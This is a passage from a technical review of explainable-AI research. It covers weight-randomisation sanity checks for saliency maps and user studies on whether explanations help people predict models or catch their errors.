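Ranked by absolute value, pixel 3 comes first in both products, pixel 5 second and the black pixels last, so the rank correlation is +1. When the signs are kept, the highest pixel in one product is the lowest in the other, and the correlation is −1. The gradients alone are only weakly correlated (−0.3 by absolute value and 0.2 with signs). The agreement in absolute value comes from the input, which is a factor in both products. If pixel 5 had ranked above pixel 3 in one of them, the correlation by absolute value would still have been 0.875, because the three black pixels would have tied for last place in both. In a real image, the random signs agree about half the time, so the signed correlation is near zero rather than −1.

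Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped to invent Integrated Gradients, had already made much of this argument in *A Note about*, their reply to a workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives them a score of zero. When two otherwise random lists of positive numbers share zeros in half their places, their rank correlation exceeds 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation on the non-black pixels only, and it dropped to about 0.4. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image correlate at 0.424 on average, so multiplying by the input accounts for the remaining correlation. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero.

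They also pointed out that rescaling each map to the full range of brightness hides how large the scores are. In the randomised network, the scores added up to almost zero, but the map looked as vivid as before. Their reply covers one method on one dataset, and they did not claim that the method is trustworthy.

The *Sanity Checks* paper reports correlations with and without the scores' signs, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers. They still disagree about the picture people look at. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. This seems likely from the examples, but they didn't test it on any analysts. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours would help, as long as the viewer knows what the colours should look like for a trained network.

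### Why some maps look like edge detectors

An edge detector, such as the Sobel filter that Hooker and colleagues used as a control, depends on neither a model nor training data, so it cannot explain a model. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with several saliency maps of the same photographs. It looked very similar to the maps from Guided Backprop and its variants, which also barely changed when the model's weights did. Edges often coincide with the object in a picture, so someone who sees them highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the object.

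They traced the effect in a very small network with one convolutional layer. It moves a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the image, passes each result through a rectifier and adds everything up. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the rectifier is on and 0 where it is off, the gradient for a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

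The image affects the gradient only by switching rectifiers on or off. In a uniform area, the rectifiers are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradients differ.

A one-dimensional version makes this concrete. Let each unit compute −1 times the pixel on its left, plus 0.5 times its own pixel, plus 0.8 times the pixel on its right. In a long row of pixels, the brightness falls from 5 to 1 at one point. Every unit is on except the two beside the drop, whose sums are −1.7 and −3.7. Across the drop, the gradients are

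$$\ldots,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 1.3,\ 0.8,\ -1.0,\ -0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ \ldots$$

The map is flat except at the edge, although the network is untrained and its weights are arbitrary. The gradient is still correct, since it gives the rates at which the output changes with the input. The edge appears in the map because of the architecture, which may similarly affect any explanation of a convolutional network. A linear model has no such structure, so with random weights its gradient map is white noise. Adebayo and colleagues say only that perhaps the same mechanism operates in deep networks. For Guided Backprop, they cite theoretical work by Weili Nie and others, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

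### Whether the task is to blame

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps for trained and random networks need not be a fault of the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks can react only to the digit, and a faithful method could highlight it for both. ImageNet photographs have the same problem, though milder, because they usually show one centred object.

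In their terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained model looks for and which images the testers use. They propose comparing maps across a range of tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $E(x; M_t)$ is the map for a model trained on task $t$ and $E(x; M')$ is the map for a random one. A method depends on the model if this difference is clearly not zero.

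They then designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In the first, they picked half of the MNIST digits at random, cut off the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image, then trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy. In the last, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop passed all of these tests, as its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

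These experiments show that Guided Backprop maps can depend on the weights, but not that they do so on ordinary images, and Yona and Greenfeld present example maps instead of similarity scores. Someone who reads children's X-rays has to work with the images at hand, and on those the trained and random networks produced the same map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging it. They doubt that the test can distinguish between methods, since both methods they tried passed.

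### Randomising from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the cascading test and occlusion tests rank methods very differently. They replaced the patches of ImageNet photographs that each method scored highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. LRP divides the output score among the inputs by passing it back one layer at a time. Some of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, and they concede that occlusion is an imperfect measure too. They give two reasons to expect the two kinds of test to disagree.

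The first problem is that a method that outputs fresh noise every time gets close to the best possible score, because the formula for SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps, which is zero if they are statistically unrelated. Gradients in deep networks with rectifiers behave much like noise, so their low similarity may be due more to the noise than to the new weights, and the test cannot separate the two.

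The second concerns the trained lower layers, which cascading randomisation leaves in place until late in the test because it starts at the top. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate the output of a random layer. Suppose two equally large groups of signals feed into a unit with random weights, and every signal in one group is at least five times as strong as any in the other. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the chance that the weak group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 6%. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the network's outputs stayed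 strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects the maps, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The argument against ranking is convincing, but the most damaging result for Guided Backprop still stands. The random network in the bone X-ray example had no trained layers left to preserve anything, and noise can't explain why the two maps were so similar, because it can only make maps less similar.

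Some researchers still randomise only the top layers of a network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which develops variants of LRP, compares maps before and after re-initialising the last three layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier. The paper cites the objections by Binder and colleagues and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic.

### The revised tests

Some of the same researchers tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Neither of their two versions randomizes the model's layers from the top down.

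Their smooth version randomises from the bottom layer up and averages the maps from about 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing the results. This removes much of the noise that had favoured gradient methods. Averaging made gradient maps from before and after randomisation look considerably more similar, but barely affected Guided Backprop maps. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a modest part of the difference between methods.

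Their efficient version compares no maps at all. It sorts a map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram as a measure of complexity, and repeats this after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network. They reason that a random network has less definite outputs, so a faithful map of it should be more complex, which makes $q$ positive. In this version, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

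That reversal deserves caution, because a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If a method moved every highlight from the bird to the sky and kept the same scores, $q$ would be zero even though the map highlighted a different part of the image. Added speckle could also give a map a positive $q$ without changing its outline. In some settings, the test also ranked random maps above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins.

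Hedström and colleagues checked whether the tests themselves are reliable, meaning that their results should stay stable after tiny changes to the image or the weights and differ after large ones. In all 16 of their settings, one of the revised tests was more reliable than the original, though in one setting the margin was only 0.001. No test scored above 0.74 out of a maximum of 1. They report that the explanations from every method changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passes the yes-or-no version of the test. That version sets a very low bar, and passing it is compatible with the 2018 finding that some pairs of maps look identical to a person.

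### Text, object detectors and newer methods

The results for images do not transfer directly to text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients, with and without the factor $(x - x_0)$, to Inception and to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On images, the full method kept the outline of the object as they randomised the network, while the version without the factor soon looked random and had about half the SSIM. On text, both versions lost nearly all similarity once they randomised the top layer.

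Their explanation is that a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the scores for the whole list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel out, so the input factor leaves no visible pattern. The averages come from only ten examples, and the correlations varied more on text than on images. They recommend comparing the maps with and without the factor, which takes little effort and shows how much of a map merely reproduces the picture.

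For object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image and name them, the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each on three detectors. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map of a detector with random weights still looked like an edge drawing. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two Guided Backprop versions scored 1 and the two Integrated Gradients versions scored 5.

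EfficientDet-D0 has none of the rectifiers that Guided Backprop modifies, so on that detector the method is just an ordinary gradient. Its success there is not evidence of how it works on other models. On Faster R-CNN, the random network's maps had a checkerboard pattern, which inflated the SSIM. The ranking of the detectors is tentative because it is based on 15 images and subjective scoring. The paper also sets no clear threshold for passing. It states that every method passed because the maps changed, but its captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing.

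Results in the latest work still depend on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a medical image classifier with a built-in map of the evidence, and the measures disagreed about how much this map changed after full randomisation. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which by itself would suggest a clear failure, but the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though they rank their pixels in opposite orders.

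*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a related disagreement between similarity measures for LIME and KernelSHAP, another method that alters regions of the input. On VGG-16 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, their maps kept an edge similarity (HOG) of about 0.86 after randomisation, but the rank correlation was low. Both methods begin by dividing the image into patches of similar colour, and randomising the weights changes the scores inside the patches but not their borders.

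*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for its original purpose. Its new method finds a set of pixels that is enough to preserve the classifier's output, and the resulting maps look like edge drawings. On 100 ImageNet images, fully randomising the model's weights reduced the correlation between the maps from before and after to 0.28, and the selected areas overlapped by only 4%. The method is therefore not just an edge detector.

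### What follows from a pass or a failure

Adebayo and colleagues generalize the argument. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave the explanation the same. A method is unsuitable for any task that depends on something it is invariant to. A hospital that wants to know whether its pneumonia classifier relies on a metal marker can't find out from a map that would look the same with random weights. The map might still be useful for a question about the architecture alone, or for outlining shapes in an image.

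Evidence since 2018 shows that whether a saliency method fails a weight-randomisation test depends on the particular combination of method, model, images, display and similarity measure. For example, Guided Backprop failed on bone X-rays but passed on pairs of small photographs. The relevant test for a practical decision therefore uses the user's own model and images, randomises the model fully, and shows the trained and randomised models' maps side by side in the form that users will see. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, compares these two maps with each other and, as a useful control, with the input, which can reveal a map that mostly copies the weather data.

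Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and draw the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would change the whole picture, so the program would pass every version of the test that compares maps, but its pictures would explain nothing. Real methods are better than this, but gradient maps, which passed in 2018, did no better than a random ranking of pixels in Hooker and colleagues' retraining benchmark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method that passes both the weight test and the label test may still be uninformative for the task.

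Researchers can also design a method to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map when the network has learned from randomised data. This removes a real defect, but it does not show that the remaining scores match what a trained network computes or that they would help anyone predict its next output.

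## Do explanations help people predict a model?

In the learning phase of a simulation experiment, such as the one with lay people and X-rays, all participants see examples and some also see explanations. In the test phase, everyone predicts the model's outputs for new inputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

### Good scores without understanding

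People can do well on such a test without learning anything about the model, for example by reading the answer off the explanation. LIME explanations are usually shown with the model's predicted probability for the input, and anyone who sees that number for a test input knows the output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical attribution method that encodes only the classifier's output. Participants could use it to predict the classifier perfectly without knowing how it works. Experimenters can prevent this by explaining only the learning examples, not the test inputs. In a counterfactual test, they can explain the original input and ask about an edited one.

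People also learn about a model from examples alone. After seeing fifty inputs and outputs, most participants will have noticed something about how the model behaves, with or without a heat map. The comparison group therefore has to see the same examples without explanations, or researchers will credit the explanations with what participants learned from the examples.

The third problem is that a good model is usually right, so participants can often predict its output just by giving the correct answer. Suppose a film-review classifier is 81% accurate. A participant who ignores it and always gives the true label will score 81% on ordinary reviews. If the experimenter chooses the reviews so that the classifier is wrong about half of them, the same participant will score 50%, which is no better than chance.

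An explanation can also seem to help people predict a model when it only helps them judge the true label. A participant who judges 70% of the reviews correctly would match the 81%-accurate classifier about 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.19), as long as the participant's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If highlighted words helped this person judge 90% of the reviews correctly, the match would rise to about 75%, even though the person had learned nothing about the classifier. On data balanced so that the classifier is right half the time, the score would be 50% in both cases. But the classifier fails more often on balanced data than in ordinary use, so participants' scores don't show how well they would predict it in ordinary use.

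Experimenters should also require an answer for every input. If participants can skip the hard ones, they could get a perfect score with a rule that covers only one review in twenty.

### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first simulation tests with all four safeguards. They used a text classifier that labels film review excerpts as positive or negative, with 80.93% accuracy. They also used a tabular classifier that predicts from a personal record whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with 83.49% accuracy.

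The study tested LIME, Anchors and three of its own methods. The prototype method shows the most similar known case and the features that matter most to the similarity. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that ends in a different output. The composite method combines the other four. The prototype method is itself a neural network, so participants in that group were predicting the outputs of a slightly different classifier from the one used in the other groups.

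The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a new method and dataset. After exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. The student then answered the same questions again with explanations of the original inputs. The edits changed the output half the time.

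The table gives the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
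| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised it in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032). Without explanations, students had averaged about 71% on tabular data and 63% in counterfactual tests.

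### No effect found, or no effect?

The other 18 results are inconclusive and don't show that the explanations did nothing. For the composite on text, the interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15, so the method could be mildly harmful or very useful. With a margin of 9.6 points, an experiment would detect a true gain of 5 points only about one time in six, and a true gain of 10 points about half the time. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because the intervals are wide.

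The intervals are wide because there were few students. The 39 tests were split among ten combinations of method and dataset, so each combination had about four people. Two hundred answers from four people give much less information than one answer each from two hundred people, and the statistical analysis accounted for this.

The two positive results are also weaker than they look. The table contains 20 comparisons, and if no method had any effect, about one of them would still be expected to have a p-value below .05 by chance. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .0025, and neither p-value is close to that. The comparisons also overlap, because the text and tabular columns divide the 2,166 responses by dataset and the other two columns divide the same responses by type of test. LIME's 11.25 points are therefore an average over forward and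 counterfactual tests, and the table doesn't show whether LIME helped with both.

Colin and colleagues object to the order of the rounds. Every student answered first without explanations and then with them, on the same inputs, and no group took the test twice without explanations. Practice may have contributed to the gains, though tiredness could have reduced them. Some students also said they had trouble remembering the learning examples, which they weren't allowed to look at while predicting.

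An edited film review shows how an explanation can help people predict a model. "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the classifier classified both versions as positive. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a negative weight to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a similar word. Among students who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three of six to five of six.

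In another example, a review called a film "bittersweet". Changing this word to "teary" and replacing two others flipped the model's output from positive to negative. The Anchors rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" is almost always positive, which doesn't help people predict the output once that word is removed. LIME gave tiny weights to all three words that changed. After people saw the explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers were correct, and no method improved accuracy over the first round.

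### Students' ratings of the explanations

Hase and Bansal also had the students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Such ratings could replace the prediction test if people could recognise a useful explanation. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings on both datasets, but the composite didn't clearly improve prediction on either.

In the counterfactual test, higher ratings did not predict correct answers at the level of single answers. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the interval for the change in accuracy was −2.9 to 5.2 points on text and −2.6 to 5.3 on tabular data. These intervals are narrower than those for the methods, but they still allow a real association, and a gain of five points for each step on a seven-point scale would be large enough to matter. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that there is no relationship.

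### Examples taught more than heat maps did

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answers questions about photographs. The model had predictable quirks. For instance, it tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it based its counts of people on the general look of the scene.

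Each of 280 online workers saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others predicted its exact answer, which was much harder because the model could choose from 1,000 answers. During training, some groups found out after each guess what the model had done.

This feedback raised accuracy at predicting success or failure by about 13 points, from 62.66%. It raised accuracy at predicting exact answers from 21.27% to 51.11%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%, so the workers with feedback had learned more than just that answer.

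They then added explanations: a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), maps of the image regions and words to which the model gave most weight, or Grad-CAM maps. None made a statistically significant difference to workers who already had feedback. Explanations shown only during training didn't help either, nor did explanations shown at test time to workers who had received no feedback. A study without a feedback-only group might have credited the maps with the whole 30 points. (Hase and Bansal write that no earlier study compared explained examples with unexplained ones, but this one did.)

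The maps may still have contained useful information. A small neural network given the question and image features predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy, and one given the question and the Grad-CAM map reached 73%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw no conclusions about how these networks compare with people, but the result suggests that people may fail to use information in an explanation. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

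### A linear model that people couldn't predict

A linear model's coefficients are an exact account of how it computes its output, so testing people on one can show whether unfaithful explanations are the only reason they struggle to predict models. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) ran this test with models that detect fake hotel reviews. People can tell fake reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time, while a linear model that weighs single words reached 87.8% accuracy and BERT reached 89.8%. Participants therefore couldn't predict the models' outputs well just by judging for themselves whether a review was fake.

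The study had 173 participants in seven groups. In the training phase, participants guessed whether the model would call a review genuine or fake, then saw the output and, in most groups, a version of the review with the influential words highlighted. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, while the output and highlights updated after each change. After every two training reviews, participants saw one test review without an explanation, so that they had less time to forget. On average, each participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

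Even so, the explanations did not improve prediction. For the linear model, accuracy was 53.1% without the coefficients and 54.5% with them. The estimated effect, adjusted for which reviews people saw, was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.1 to 6.7). For BERT, accuracy was 57.1% in the control group, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with Integrated Gradients. These intervals are narrower than Hase and Bansal's for most comparisons and make a gain of 10 points unlikely, though a gain of 4 or 5 remains possible.

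People probably find the model hard to predict because a hotel review has dozens of words whose effects they would have to add up. Knowing that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" doesn't tell them the total. Experiments on apartment prices also suggest this, since people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

Explanations did help people edit reviews to change a model's output, a task that requires finding an influential word but not working out the combined effect of all the words. The most effective explanations came from a linear "student" model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. Participants saw highlights based on the student's coefficients and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class. On test reviews, without the highlights or list, they changed BERT's output 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the control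 group. They also lowered its confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2. Yet they predicted BERT's outputs no better than the control group did (55.7% against 57.1%).

Other explanations helped less. Integrated Gradients helped people edit only while the highlights were visible, and LIME did not help in either phase. For the linear model, the paper's text reports a significant benefit of about 3 points on test reviews, but its table of estimates gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

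Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks because they reveal differences between explanation methods that don't show up in prediction tests. Editing tasks also measure a different skill, because a person can get a fake review past a filter by finding a few words that work, without knowing how all the words combine. They would need to know that to predict which reviews the filter will reject.

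### Where heat maps do help

Colin and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped people predict a model's output on images. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed data from the roughly 720 who passed all the checks, with about 30 people in each group. Each worker saw only one kind of explanation, or none, which avoids the problem with the order of rounds.

People completed three rounds, each with five explained examples and seven unexplained test images. The examples stayed on screen during the test, so people didn't have to remember them. In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images. A control group saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which do not depend on the classifier. If these maps had helped, the benefit might have come from people paying more attention.

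The tasks were quite different:

- The husky and wolf classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- The leaf classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't easily separate by shape, using fine details such as veins and edges.
- The fox classifier was ResNet-50, which often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

The usefulness score is accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means no benefit, and scores in bold are significant improvements.

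| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM had a large effect on the husky task. In the last round, people who had seen its maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. The benefit was smaller on the leaves, partly because the group without maps already scored 78.6% in the last round. No method helped on the foxes.

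The best type of map depended on the size of the feature the classifier used. Grad-CAM highlights whole regions, which suits a snowy background but not the veins of a leaf. Plain gradient maps, which highlight scattered single pixels, tied for the lowest score among the real maps on huskies and for the highest on leaves.

Colin and colleagues attribute the failure on foxes to a limit of heat maps, which show where the important region is but not which of its features matter. If the map highlights the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. The location is enough when the highlighted regions look obviously different, as snow and grass do, but the ears of two foxes look much alike. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes were and found high similarity for every method on the foxes. They suggest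 that maps stop being useful above some level of similarity, but Integrated Gradients was an exception on the leaves. It helped there even though the regions it highlighted were as similar as any on the foxes.

They also conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the group shown control maps did slightly worse than the group without maps on two tasks and slightly better on the third.

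The husky and hotel review studies suggest that explanations are more helpful for predicting a model when it follows a simple rule, though two studies can't establish this. The husky classifier followed one rule that a person can state in a sentence and apply to the next picture. A model that adds up hundreds of word weights has no such rule, so a list of the influential words in one review does little to help people predict its output on the next.

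### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than heat maps and can state a general rule. But these explanations may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) set faithfulness aside and asked whether such explanations help people predict the model's next answer.

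The study used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step first or by justifying the answer afterwards. All three models were already old when the study appeared. Participants saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it.

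There were seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. For the other four, Hong and Roth made controlled edits to the original question by adding a relevant fact, replacing the key term with a related one, changing a quantifier (from "all" to "some", for example) or reversing an assumption. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and its follow-up was whether Oscars modified to match a pin's size, shape and weight could replace them.

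Twenty-eight volunteers, all students, predicted GPT-4's answers. The table gives their accuracy in percent, from 100 questions for each type of follow-up.

| Follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fact added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced | 76 | 80 |
| Quantifier changed | 82 | 84 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
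| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The overall gain is about 15 extra correct answers in 700, or about 2 percentage points. Hong and Roth call it modest and uneven, but they ran no significance test. A rough calculation that treats the 1,400 answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The largest gain for any one type is six answers in a hundred. The order of rounds was also fixed, as in Hase and Bansal's study.

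Confidence rose far more than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who feel much surer but are hardly more accurate are less able to notice when they are wrong.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a fact or criterion that also settled the follow-up. They didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. That may be why people scored below 50%, worse than chance, on reversed assumptions. In one case, an explanation about mail carriers mentioned more dangerous jobs. A participant took this as a sign of how the model would answer about police officers and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

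### When the person is another language model

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges. The explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points on average and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable with the human result, which looks far weaker, because people had to answer every question, while the judges could decline to guess and be marked wrong.

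Most of the judges' improvement came from answering more questions. When GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on follow-up questions written by GPT-4, its overall accuracy rose from 66.0% without explanations to 80.9% with them. The share of questions it answered rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If that accuracy had stayed at 86.0%, overall accuracy would still have risen to 79.0%, which accounts for 13 of the 15 points. A few rows of the published results contain errors. They list an overall accuracy higher than the share of questions answered, which is impossible when unanswered questions count as wrong.

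The choice of follow-up mattered even more for the judges than for people. With the same step-by-step explanations from GPT-4, the stronger judge gained 1 point when the edit added a fact and 23 points when it changed a quantifier. The volunteers had gained most when the edit added a fact. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look useless or excellent by choosing different edits. On the questions both groups answered, the judges' yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random answers.

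Work from 2026 gives further reasons to be careful with machine judges. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation. It also reports that a model's step-by-step reasoning helps such judges much more than feature attributions put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these two kinds of explanation directly.

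*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five judges that ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Each judge predicted how the explained model would respond to altered prompts, with and without its explanation. Explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not improve the predictions. After the models were trained, their explanations helped the weak judges but made the strong ones less accurate. This was because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour that were often wrong.

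## Do explanations help people decide well and catch errors?

A doctor or lender who uses a model can see its output, so they have to decide whether to accept it, not predict what it will be. A good explanation would make them accept more of the model's right advice and less of its wrong advice. A single score for the accuracy of their decisions combines these two effects, so it can rise while one of them gets worse.

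Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a choice between two options. Without an explanation, a person accepts 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. An explanation makes the model more convincing, and these figures rise to 90% and 70%. Over 1,000 decisions, this gives:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 800) | 640 | 720 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 200) | 100 | 60 |
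| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 740 | 780 |

The person's accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, but the share of the model's errors they catch falls from 50% to 30%. Someone who accepted every model output without checking it would have scored 80%.

With the explanation, people rejected correct advice 80 fewer times but accepted wrong advice 40 more times. The explanation therefore did more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than twice as bad as rejecting correct advice, as it could easily be in medicine.

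In general, let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of right advice that the person accepts and $w$ the share of wrong advice. The person's accuracy is then

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-w).$$

If an explanation raises $a$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\,d$. This is positive for any model that is right more than half the time, so even a meaningless chart would improve accuracy if it made people follow the model more often. Beating the model is much harder, because the person has to correct more errors than they introduce, so $(1-p)(1-w)$ must be larger than $p\,(1-a)$. With a model that is 80% accurate, the person's rejection rate for wrong advice must be more than four times their rejection rate for right advice. In the example, it is 2.5 times as high without the explanation and three times as high with it.

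### One model, four displays

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied, so any difference in behaviour had to come from that. The model used either two features or all eight, and it was either clear, with its coefficients shown, or a black box.

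The two-feature model was simple enough to use on paper:

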